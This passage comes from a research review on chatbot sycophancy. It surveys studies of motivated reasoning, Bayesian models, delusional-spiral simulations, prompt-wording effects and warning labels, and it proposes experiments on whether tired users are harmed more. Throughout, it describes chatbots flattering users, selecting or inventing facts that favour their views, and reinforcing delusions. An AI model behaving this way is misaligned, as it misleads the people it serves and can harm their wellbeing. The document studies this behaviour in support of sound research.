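The argument about tired users depends on the assumption that a user who looked closely could detect unwarranted agreement. That is reasonable for a sum about the price of a pen, since anyone who redoes it can find the chatbot's mistake. It is less reasonable when the user wants a particular answer, or when the chatbot's reply includes only selected facts. In those cases, an alert user may accept as much unwarranted agreement as a tired one, or more.

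### Effort spent on defending an opinion

People who want to reach a particular conclusion, which is called directional motivation, can put their effort into defending it instead of testing it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, looked for it in two experiments with 126 and 136 students. Each student rated the strength of four arguments for and four against gun control or affirmative action. The researchers asked the students to set their feelings aside and told them they would later explain the controversy to other students, which should have encouraged them to be fair.

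Students still rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. This bias was clearest among students who knew a lot about politics or had strong opinions on the issue. These students also spent 25% to 50% longer on the arguments they disagreed with. When students in the second experiment wrote down their thoughts, they wrote far more about the other side's arguments, and nearly all of it was critical. In a separate task, students could open eight of 16 arguments labelled with their source, such as the National Rifle Association. The most knowledgeable third chose sources on their own side 70% to 75% of the time.

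These students could criticise an argument, but they mostly did so when they disliked it, and a sycophantic answer is one the user likes. A rested user with a business plan might pick apart a chatbot's objections but accept its praise after one reading. Tiredness would then do little to make that user more susceptible to praise, because they weren't checking it anyway. It might even make a candid adviser's objections more persuasive, because the user would have less energy to argue with them.

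Taber and Lodge also report that reading a balanced set of arguments made some students more extreme. Among the most knowledgeable students, the gap between supporters and opponents of affirmative action grew by about 27%. This result is less secure than the others because it comes from only 44 students and, as they acknowledge, many earlier attempts to find polarization by measuring opinions before and after had failed. They blame those failures on bland arguments and on scales that couldn't record a further shift by people whose opinions were already extreme.

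Dan Kahan and colleagues found a similar pattern with numbers. They showed Americans a table of results that is easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers read it correctly more often. When it was about gun control, people who were good with numbers were more divided along political lines than others, apparently because they did the harder calculation mainly when the obvious answer went against their politics. But Michael Stagnaro and colleagues later found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans, so it is doubtful that ability generally makes people more biased.

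Some apparent cases of motivated reasoning may not involve a wish for a particular answer. Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue that the evidence for motivated reasoning is unclear even on climate change, because Democrats and Republicans may just disagree about which information is credible. Taber and Lodge concede that someone who has thought hard about an issue has some reason to distrust arguments against their view. A chatbot user who wants the truth may likewise judge each answer partly by how well it fits what they already believe, which would favor sycophantic answers because they agree with the user.

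### Good reasoning from selected evidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that sycophancy can mislead even an unbiased user. The user in the analysis follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The user tells the chatbot a hypothesis and gets an example in return. A candid chatbot picks an example typical of the world as it is, but a sycophantic one picks an example that would be typical if the hypothesis were true, and the user treats it as independent evidence.

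Suppose a café owner wants to know whether customers like her new menu. She thinks it equally likely that 80% of them like it and that 20% do. She tells a chatbot that she believes the menu is a success, and asks it for some reviews. If she assumes the chatbot picks them at random, each favourable review multiplies her odds that the menu is popular by four (0.8/0.2), and each unfavourable one divides them by four. In fact, only 20% of customers like the menu. The table shows what she would typically believe after five reviews.

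| Chatbot | Favourable reviews | Odds that the menu is popular | Her confidence that it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1 of 5 | 1 to 64 | 1.5% |
| Sycophantic | 4 of 5 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |

Her arithmetic is correct, and every review may be genuine. Her mistake is assuming that the sample is fair, and she could read each review three times without discovering it. Skimming might even help her. If each review then only doubled or halved the odds, she would end up 89% sure that the menu was popular instead of 98.5%.

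Batista and Griffiths also prove a more general result:

E[p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = p(*h* | *d*₀)

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *d*₀ is what users knew at the start, *d*₁ is the sycophantic example and E is the average over many users. The proof assumes that the more strongly users believe a hypothesis, the more likely they are to state it. Their average belief is then the same after the example as before it. If many café owners start out undecided, half will tell the chatbot that their menu is popular and half that it isn't. After one sycophantic review, each owner is 80% sure of what they told the chatbot. They have all become more confident, but their average belief that the menu is popular is still 50%.

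To test this, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. They told a chatbot their guess and their confidence in it, from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed them another sequence, and they could change their guess. They made three guesses in all.

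The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, chose the sequences differently for each group. If someone guessed that the numbers go up by two, a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess might show 8, 10, 12, and one instructed to contradict it might show 2, 8, 14. Both sequences fit the true rule.

| Sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
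| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Ordinary GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as a chatbot designed to confirm people's guesses. The choice of example sequences seems to have mattered more than the tone. Another group used a chatbot that was told to validate their thinking enthusiastically but not told which sequences to show, and 11.8% of that group found the rule.

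The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could easily be due to chance. The best evidence that selection matters comes from an exploratory comparison between ordinary GPT-5.1 and random sequences. More people dropped out of the random group than the confirming group before giving a final confidence rating (16.1% against 1.8%), but not enough to explain such a large difference in confidence.

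The experiment shows that selected examples can mislead people in a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake. It also did not vary how carefully people thought, so it does not show that careful people do as badly as careless ones.

### Belief spirals in ideal users

In long conversations, a user's opinion affects what the chatbot says, which then affects the user's opinion. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate this loop in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to test whether it could explain why some people become dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs.

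In the model, the user starts out undecided about whether a claim is true. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the more strongly they believe it, the more likely they are to state it. The chatbot then collects two facts, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot says whatever best supports the user's opinion, and may make it up. The chatbot is sycophantic in a proportion π of rounds and impartial in the rest.

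The user believes the chatbot is always impartial, so each message changes the odds by a factor of (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5. Once messages favouring the false view outnumber those favouring the true one by 12, the user is over 99% sure of the false view. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral.

The simulation covered 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π, the rate at which the chatbot was sycophantic. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common when the chatbot was sycophantic in only a tenth of rounds, and when it was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became convinced of the false view.

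Spirals became less common when the chatbot could report only true facts, but they still increased with π. The probabilities in the model explain why. If the user states the false view, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can support it whenever at least one of its two facts points that way, which happens 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, of the time. If the user states the true view, the chatbot supports the false one only when both facts do, or (2/5)² = 16% of the time. When the user's confidence in the false view is *q*, the chance that the next message favours that view is

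0.64*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*)

Once a user's confidence in the false view, *q*, is above about 71%, a chatbot that is always sycophantic will support that view more than half the time. Three misleading facts in a row are enough to take an undecided user to 77%. From there, the chatbot tends to push the user further into error, even though everything it says is true. An impartial chatbot would support the false view only 40% of the time, whatever the user said, so it would tend to reduce the user's confidence in it.

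Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and try to work out how often it is. These informed users did much better. When the chatbot could invent facts and was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds, spirals were more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, they became less common because users noticed the flattery and stopped believing it. Informed users were more vulnerable to a chatbot that could only choose which true facts to present, probably because its bias was harder to detect.

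Suspecting a chatbot of sycophancy does not always protect real users either. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect their chatbots were sycophantic, but they continued to spiral into delusion.

Chandra and colleagues conclude that delusional spirals should not be seen as a symptom of lazy or irrational thinking. Their simulation does show that these spirals can happen without lazy thinking. But the chatbot is the simulated user's only source of information for 100 rounds, while real users can search the web or ask a friend, which is a large part of checking an answer. The simulation therefore shows that reasoning well about what a chatbot says is not enough, but leaves open whether checking it elsewhere would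 help.

Trusting users spiralled much more often than informed users, which also gives some support to the claim that sycophancy does more harm to tired users. If exhaustion makes people stop correcting for a chatbot's bias, they would behave like trusting users.

### Whether agreement makes people think

Absorbed users may also partly persuade themselves, by thinking of new reasons that the chatbot then approves. Theories of persuasion predict that opinions formed this way will last longer than opinions based on praise. But this can happen only if sycophantic chatbots get people to think, and on average they seem to make people think less.

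Jason Lee's Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose agreeable AI", 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart. In it, 438 people discussed a relationship problem of their own with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it or a popular model without special instructions. People found the validating chatbot more appealing, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot wrote longer replies, explained their thinking more fully and felt they had learned more. The model without special instructions had much the same effects as the validating one.

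A user's cognitive state may explain only part of how much they think about an answer. Someone who is rested and has all evening may still think little about a quarrel if the chatbot gives them nothing to disagree with. Scrutiny would then be low for everyone, and tiredness could not reduce it much further.

Taber and Lodge's students wrote most about the arguments they wanted to reject, so longer replies are not necessarily a sign of open-mindedness. Results from political conversations suggest that people do sometimes reconsider, though. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that people were most satisfied with a chatbot from their own political side that agreed with them, but responded and elaborated most when a chatbot from the other side disagreed. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 16 of 27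 people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed, compared with 9 of 29 for a balanced chatbot and 9 of 27 for one that reinforced their view. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant.

It is also unclear how much conversations with AI can strengthen people's existing opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that these conversations can make people slightly more certain. But in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 made people less confident in their views on issues such as housing and immigration. Instructing it to strengthen those views had no detectable effect.

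One possible reason is that people can't report much more certainty if they are already near the top of the scale. *Confronting Core Issues* describes this problem with people's most deeply held opinions and proposes measures that are less affected by it. But a ceiling would not explain why Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot did not push people further towards their own leanings in economic decisions. It was instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning and "the reasons they provide", which is very close to approving their own arguments.

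Taking part in a conversation may also matter less than theories of persuasion predict. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that interactive conversations with AI persuaded people little more than a single generic message did. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports that nearly 3,700 Americans took part. The AI argued against participants' views, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that agrees with its users.

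Most of these conversations were short, and chatbots can become more agreeable with longer use. Researchers at Penn State and MIT collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that four of five models were more agreeable when given those conversations as context. *Playing with the dials of belief* adds that a chatbot with a memory can develop the same themes from one session to the next. Absorbed users may therefore face a higher chance of a sycophantic answer (*p* in the formula for expected harm), however carefully they read.

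There is less evidence about what this does to users. *Technological folie à deux* describes simulated conversations in which a language model, not a person, plays a user who wonders whether colleagues deliberately left them out of a lunch. The simulated user's messages show confirmation bias, and each side's messages make the other's more paranoid. *Characterizing the spiral* cites a study in which users tended to talk for longer when chatbots endorsed their delusions. The endorsement may have kept them talking, or people with stronger delusions may both write more and receive more endorsement.

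### Quick acceptance and slow conviction

Sycophancy can therefore do harm both when a user quickly accepts an answer with little checking and when a user thinks about it at length and slowly becomes convinced.

| | Quick acceptance | Slow conviction |
|---|---|---|
| User | Tired, hurried or indifferent | Alert and absorbed |
| What persuades | Praise, confidence or a ready-made answer | Selected facts and the user's own reasons |
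| Typical harm | A rash email or purchase | A one-sided belief that the user goes on defending |
| What closer reading does | Often exposes the problem | Helps little unless the user looks for other sources |

The evidence for quick acceptance is experimental but mostly indirect. Lee's experiment, which used a flattering computer and a second task, comes closest to a direct test. The flattery experiments by Chaiken and by Chan and Sengupta also support quick acceptance, while the results on AI advice under time pressure are mixed.

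On slow conviction, Batista and Griffiths' puzzle and the political experiments with one-sided facts provide good evidence that selected information can mislead people who pay attention to it. The evidence that such beliefs keep growing over weeks is much weaker, consisting of simulations, correlations and individual cases. Hall and Hart's results also suggest that most people think less when a chatbot agrees with them.

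Severe cases may be rare, but Chandra and colleagues cite a count of almost 300 documented cases of delusional spiralling and reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Nobody has counted the people who develop a milder conviction, such as an unfair view of a sibling.

The claim that sycophancy does more harm to tired users fits cases where people accept an answer quickly, but they can also become convinced of that answer gradually. Someone who accepts a chatbot's assessment of their marriage late one night may spend the following weeks, fully rested, finding reasons to believe it.

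## How to test whether the harm depends on the user's state

Lee's 2010 experiment with a flattering computer and a second task comes close to testing the claim about tired users, but it predates modern chatbots. A new test would need two parts, because a user's state can affect the harm in two ways. Tired or hurried people may write messages that draw more sycophantic answers, which would raise *p* in the formula for expected harm. They may also accept more of those answers, which would raise *a*. Researchers can test the first effect by sending messages to AI models, but they need human participants to test the second.

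### Whether tired or hurried users get more sycophantic answers

The best evidence that a user's state can affect a model's answers concerns sadness. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. They compared each warm model with its original on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models made more mistakes, and the size of the difference depended on what else the user's message contained.

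| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| A remark about high or low stakes | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |

Training itself does not explain the gap. Training three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style raised error rates by at most 3 points and sometimes lowered them.

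These mistakes were not necessarily sycophantic, because the user had not stated an opinion. When users stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and when users also expressed an emotion, it was 12.1 points higher. Emotion therefore seems to have added little to the gap once users had stated a wrong belief.

Models without this training may not react to emotion. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight models 200 questions and had a scripted user push a wrong answer or an opinion three times. When the user only repeated the claim, the models ended up endorsing it in 15.0% of conversations. Expressions of despair, joy or anxiety did not raise that figure. Ibrahim and colleagues' results may therefore apply mainly to assistants that developers have trained to be warm, such as companion chatbots.

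The subject of the conversation mattered far more. The models in Yang and colleagues' study gave in on 1.3% of well-established facts, 29.7% of difficult logic puzzles and 77.0% of personal choices. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Religion and philosophy rank higher among Copilot users' topics in the early hours, so people who are up late may get more sycophancy simply because of what they ask.

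A rushed user might also leave out phrases such as "I think" and state an opinion as a fact, which could affect the model's answer. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, gave five models questions about images such as clock faces and pathology slides. They then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, adding a wrong answer to the message. The table shows how often, on average, the five models switched to the wrong answer.

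| How the user put the wrong answer | Models switched to it |
|---|---|
| "The answer is X." | 57.9% |
| As an expert's view | 45.1% |
| As the view of everyone the user had consulted | 39.8% |
| "I believe the correct answer is X." | 30.2% |
| As something the user was absolutely convinced of | 24.0% |

If hurried users write like the first row, they could get considerably more sycophancy than people who take the time to say they are giving an opinion. But brevity alone doesn't explain the result, because in a follow-up test with other wordings, "It's X" changed the models' answers less often (47%) than "The correct answer is X" (68%). The models may have treated the more formal sentence as information supplied with the question.

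Short messages are also a poor sign of hurry. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) describes an experiment that used a delay to encourage people to write longer prompts. Some participants wrote long prompts anyway, some preferred to hold down a button and wait, and others wrote more because of the delay.

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found that plain statements drew less sycophancy than expressions of belief or conviction. They took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as a statement, a belief and a conviction. The three models they tested showed almost no sycophancy when asked questions, more when given statements and most when given convictions. This conflicts with what Islam and colleagues found, perhaps because the two studies measured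 different things. Islam and colleagues counted correct answers that a model gave up, while Dubois and colleagues had AI graders score agreement and flattery on topics with no clear answer. A hurried user who types a quick question may therefore get less sycophancy than one who types a quick assertion, but nobody seems to have measured which hurried users do more often.

Models appear to answer factual questions about as accurately when users show indifference. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 questions. Accuracy differed by at most 4 percentage points between users who said they were "just curious" and users who said the answer was for a very important project. It differed by at most 2 points between users who said the model need not be accurate and users who told it not to let them down. By contrast, presenting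 a wrong answer as something "we think" reduced accuracy by 29 points, to 28%.

Researchers have also tested urgent wording, though in prompts that didn't include a user's opinion for the model to agree with. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) reports that nearly all models gave shorter answers when the request sounded urgent. On one set of questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's average answer shrank from 289 to 259 tokens (roughly, word fragments), while the model's accuracy hardly changed. In personal advice, shorter answers could leave out caveats, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

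### A test with matched messages

To find out whether a user's state affects sycophancy, researchers could send models messages that are identical except for signs of that state. Suppose a user writes that their brother wants to borrow £3,000 to open a food truck. The user favours lending him the money in half of the messages and opposes it in the other half. Each message also includes one of these sentences.

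| Sign of | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Hurry | I have to give him an answer in five minutes. |
| Tiredness | I've been awake since yesterday morning. |
| Indifference | I don't really mind how this turns out. |
| Nothing | I'm writing this at the kitchen table. |

The kitchen-table sentence makes the messages about the same length, so that any difference comes from the sign of the user's state, not from extra words.

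Opposite opinions are essential, because a good adviser may also respond to a user's state. Telling an exhausted person to sleep on the decision is sensible advice, not sycophancy. Sycophancy in state *s* is the effect of the user's opinion on the advice:

sycophancy(*s*) = P(advises lending | user wants to lend, *s*) − P(advises lending | user doesn't want to, *s*)

This invented example shows how a comparison without opposite opinions could mislead.

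| Messages | Advises lending if user wants to | Advises lending if user doesn't | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of hurry | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Hurried, if the model only becomes more positive | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Hurried, if the model becomes more sycophantic | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

A researcher who tested only users who want to lend the money could not tell the two hurried rows apart, because agreement rises from 70% to 80% in both.

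*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) uses pairs of this kind but takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two percentages instead of the difference. In its tests of six models, sycophancy was generally higher when users sounded more certain, and highest when they combined certainty with a command. Tired or impatient users may give more commands, so the test should include messages such as "Just tell me it's fine." *SyPS* (2026) provides similar templates, including one where the user says they really need to hear that their view is reasonable.

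For factual questions, Seo and colleagues' measures are more informative. Their sycophancy rate is the share of questions a model answers correctly on its own but incorrectly once the user suggests a wrong answer. Their correction rate is the share it answers incorrectly on its own but correctly once the user suggests the right answer. If signs of hurry raise both rates, the model is following hurried users more whether they are right or wrong, which helps the former and harms the latter.

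Researchers need to test several wordings for each state. In Islam and colleagues' follow-up test, different wordings of the same plain statement produced rates from 47% to 68%, a range that could easily hide an effect of tiredness or be mistaken for one. Researchers also need to test many topics, especially personal ones, for which there is the least evidence.

Real users who are tired also rarely say so. They may make typing errors, leave out details or assert things they would normally ask about. Researchers could therefore have the same people write about the same problem when rested and when tired, then send both versions to the same models. This would show how tiredness changes people's messages and how models respond to them. Researchers would have to vary which version people write first, since people usually describe a problem differently the second time.

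The test should also include the settings that hurried people choose. Yang and colleagues reran two models with maximum reasoning, which takes longer. On difficult puzzles, the models adopted the user's wrong answer in 19.2% and 12.5% of conversations without reasoning, and in none with maximum reasoning. A user who picks the quickest setting might therefore get more sycophancy even if their message gives no sign of hurry.

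### An experiment with people

The missing experiment would randomly assign people both to a sycophantic or candid AI and to a normal state or one that reduces scrutiny. Participants would make decisions that have a right answer but take some work to check, such as whether a small business's budget adds up or which of two contracts costs less.

All participants would first answer the questions while rested and unhurried. A few days later, they would see their answers again, discuss them with the AI and decide whether to change them. Collecting the first answers beforehand keeps tired participants from starting with more mistakes for the sycophantic AI to confirm, so any difference between states comes from how participants respond to the AI. In everyday use, people also form opinions while tired, so a further experiment should let participants give their first answers while tired and measure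 the total harm.

The questions should produce a mixture of right and wrong first answers.

| User's first answer | Sycophantic AI | Candid AI | If the user accepts what the AI says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Agrees | Corrects it | Keeps the mistake with the sycophantic AI, fixes it with the candid one |
| Right | Agrees | Agrees | Keeps the right answer with either |

Researchers can measure the harm sycophancy does by looking at users who were wrong and had their mistakes confirmed when a candid adviser would have corrected them. They can also check whether suspicion does harm by looking at users who were right, since an alert user who is put off by the praise may abandon a correct answer. If tired users keep more of both their right and their wrong answers after praise, they have become less suspicious rather than worse at telling good advice from bad.

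Naveed and Fain's accurate chatbot is a good model for the candid AI. Its instructions were to judge claims on their merits and change its position only if given new evidence or a valid reason, but also to stay respectful and not disagree for the sake of it. The two AIs should also write at similar length and in equally simple language.

If people chat freely, a tired person's messages may change what the AI says, which would mix the effect of tiredness on *p* with its effect on *a*. Researchers could avoid this by writing the AI's main answers in advance. This would be less realistic, so they could also run a version with live conversations and compare the results.

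The experiment should also include people in both states who reconsider their answers without AI. Without them, researchers could show whether a sycophantic AI is worse than a candid one, but not whether it is worse than no AI.

### Checking that the conditions worked

Time pressure is the easiest state to produce. In *Time Pressure and System Delays in Information Search*, Crescenzi, Kelly and Azzopardi unexpectedly told half their participants that they had only five minutes for each search task, about half the average time people took in an earlier study. These participants rated how hurried they felt at 4.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the others, and spent less time on each document (8.8 seconds against 14.1). Both measures are useful because people can feel rushed without reading any less.

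Delays in the search system also made people feel slightly more time pressure. If a sycophantic AI and a candid one responded at different speeds, the difference could affect how rushed users felt, and the test would no longer compare only the advice. The two should therefore take equally long to respond.

Fatigue is harder to produce, and the few minutes of demanding work common in ego depletion research are not enough. Researchers could test hospital staff after a run of night shifts and after several days off, in random order. To vary motivation, they could pay some people for correct answers and others a fixed amount, and give neither group feedback until the end. Because these states affect scrutiny differently, each needs its own experiment.

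Researchers must also measure how closely users check answers. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded how long people spent reviewing an AI's answer and consulting sources, and whether they chose to use the answer unchanged. Of the 540 answers, 360 broke one of the user's requirements. Including some sound answers lets researchers distinguish careful users, who reject only the flawed answers, from distrustful users, who reject everything. Reading time alone is ambiguous, because an exhausted person may take longer and notice less.

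Rested raters who aren't participants should check that the sycophantic AI is more sycophantic, as intended. Rehani and colleagues' scale would suit this, since it doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. The participants' own ratings can't serve as the check, because tired participants may miss flattery that rested ones would notice. Whether they do is part of what the experiment is meant to test.

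Excluding inattentive participants would also remove part of the effect being studied, particularly in the experiment on motivation. Researchers should screen participants before assigning them to a state, and keep those who later skim or ignore the AI in the main analysis.

### Decisions and a follow-up

Tests should measure decisions as well as opinions and confidence ratings, because people may agree with an AI without acting on it. Participants could decide how much of a £10 bonus to stake on their answer, or whether to send a real email. Some of these decisions should be final and others open to change. If tired users do worse only when a decision is final, the danger lies mostly in decisions they can't undo.

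About a week later, when everyone has rested, the researchers should ask the same questions again without the AI and let people reverse any decisions that are still open. This would show whether tired users' mistakes last, and whether rested users, who may have taken in more of the AI's reasons, have become more committed to their own mistakes. An experiment that ended with the conversation could miss this growing commitment and make sycophancy look safer for alert people than it is. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* shows that following users for weeks is feasible, and its data are public, so researchers could use them to estimate how many people will drop out.

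### How many people the experiment needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations is

*N* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 31.36 / *d*²

where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and 0.84 from the 80% chance. If a sycophantic AI shifts people's decisions by 0.4 standard deviations compared with a candid one, researchers need about 196 people to detect it.

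The claim about tired users needs an interaction. Suppose sycophancy has an effect of 0.3 standard deviations on rested users and 0.5 on tired ones. The average is still 0.4, but researchers now have to detect a difference of δ = 0.2 between two effects, with four groups of people:

*N* = 16 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² = 125.44 / δ²

This comes to about 3,136 people, 16 times as many. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. The number quadruples again because the estimate combines the random errors of four averages instead of two, and each average comes from a quarter of the participants instead of half.

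Testing the same people in both states would require fewer participants, because each person is compared with themselves. The last column of the table shows how many would be needed if the correlation between people's results in the two states is 0.5.

| Difference between the two effects | Different people in each state | Same people in both states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 502 | 125 |
| 0.3 | 1,394 | 348 |
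| 0.2 | 3,136 | 784 |
| 0.1 | 12,544 | 3,136 |

These figures don't include people who have no AI or who miss the follow-up. People tested twice may learn how the AI behaves the first time, but researchers can balance this by varying the order. Testing people twice is probably the only practical way to study sleep loss. Researchers are unlikely to keep 1,500 people awake all night, but 125 shift workers would be enough if exhaustion has a large effect.

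Most existing studies of sycophancy would have been too small to test reliably whether the harm depends on the user's state. With 800 people, about as many as in each of Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, researchers would have a 29% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. With 200, as in Naveed and Fain's study of policy discussions, they would have an 11% chance.

A study can easily be too small to detect an interaction, even when it detects a main effect. For *In a Hurry*, a study of web searches, Allen, Beijen and colleagues (2023) combined four time limits with four page layouts and chose a sample size to detect a moderate effect. The 486 participants did considerably worse with less time, but the study found no interaction between time limit and layout. With only about 30 people for each combination, it would probably have missed any interaction that wasn't large.

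### Why simulated users can't settle the question

Having a language model play 3,000 tired users would be much cheaper than recruiting real ones. In *When AI Flatters Too Much*, Hu (2026) had 128 simulated people aged 18 to 25 discuss self-driving cars and the effects of AI on society with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, but did not vary how tired they were. They rated the sycophantic chatbot as more trustworthy, but their opinions and their willingness to rely on the chatbot did not differ significantly between the two groups. They also noticed only one of the sycophantic chatbot's intended features, validation. Hu describes the results as exploratory and warns that simulated users may repeat biases in their training data and miss the complexity of real people's thinking.

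The problem with simulated users is worse for fatigue. A model told to act tired or rushed has no real sleep loss or deadline to affect its answers, so it produces what its training data suggest such a person would say. Since many people believe that tired people are gullible, a simulated tired user may well be gullible too, and the study would then reproduce the assumption it was meant to test. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of how the model simulates tired or rushed users.

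Simulated users are still useful for finding confusing instructions or checking that a sycophantic AI stays sycophantic over several turns. They can also help with the test of matched messages, because that test measures how a model behaves. But a simulated tired user may not write like a real one, so messages from real people would be better.

### Results that would count against the claim

A result that isn't statistically significant does not count against the claim if the experiment was too small to detect a plausible effect. Researchers should decide in advance how large an interaction would matter in practice, then check whether the results rule it out. If an experiment with 3,136 people found no difference at all between the effects of sycophancy on rested and tired users, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.14. That would rule out a difference of 0.2 but not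 one of 0.1. Ruling out 0.1 would take about 6,100 people.

The other measurements would show which part of the argument is wrong. Researchers could test whether people can detect unwarranted agreement at all by paying an extra group of rested participants to look for it.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Rested people paid to look for unwarranted agreement can't find it | Close reading offers little protection |
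| Tired people check as carefully as rested people | They compensate for their tiredness |
| Tired people check less, but sycophancy adds no more to their mistakes | People don't reject bad answers mainly by checking them |
| Sycophancy adds more to tired people's mistakes at first, but not a week later | The extra harm is limited to decisions people can't undo |

The second result would count against the claim only if people were actually tired, so the experiment needs a separate measure of their state. The strongest evidence against the claim would be that sycophancy does more harm to rested people than to tired ones. This could happen if rested people learn more from a candid adviser's objections or are more easily convinced by slanted arguments.

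Tired users could be more likely to accept a sycophantic answer and still come to no more harm, if their messages prompt fewer such answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant gives rested users sycophantic answers in 50% of consultations, and they accept 40% of those answers. If tired users' messages prompt sycophantic answers in only 40% of consultations, and they accept 50% of them, both groups accept a sycophantic answer in 20% of consultations. An experiment with prepared answers would correctly find that tired users are more vulnerable, but only the test with matched messages would show that they come to no more harm.

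## How to protect users who are not checking closely

Developers can protect tired, hurried or indifferent users without waiting for the missing experiment. They can make the model less sycophantic for everyone, change its behaviour when they suspect a user isn't checking closely, or prompt users to check. Researchers have tested this last approach the most, but it depends on attention, which these users are short of.

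### Warning users about sycophancy

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. Some saw a banner above the chat saying the chatbot was AI, not human. Others saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a third group saw the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. The rest saw no banner.

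Telling users the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The table shows the effects of the two more explicit warnings in standard deviations, compared with no banner.

| Outcome | Warning about sycophancy | Warning that also mentioned harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Belief that the chatbot was objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
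| Belief in being right about the conflict | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI but not how much it influences them, because only the effects in the first three rows are statistically significant. But the contrast is less sharp than that, because the warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by almost as much as they reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity. The 95% confidence intervals also include reductions in that belief of up to 0.20, and the researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter.

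Even so, the warnings probably didn't prevent most of the harm. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a reduction of 0.20 standard deviations would be 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, compared with the 1.04-point gap between the sycophantic and critical chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' live chats.

Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026) tested six ways of raising awareness of sycophancy in a study of 3,982 people. They similarly found that warnings changed people's ratings of the AI more than its influence on them.

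A possible reason is that the warnings in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment did not make people feel any less understood, validated or cared for. People may have trusted the chatbot less on reflection and still enjoyed its support, in much the same way that Chan and Sengupta's shoppers distrusted a flattering store and later favoured its coupon. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people may accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on themselves.

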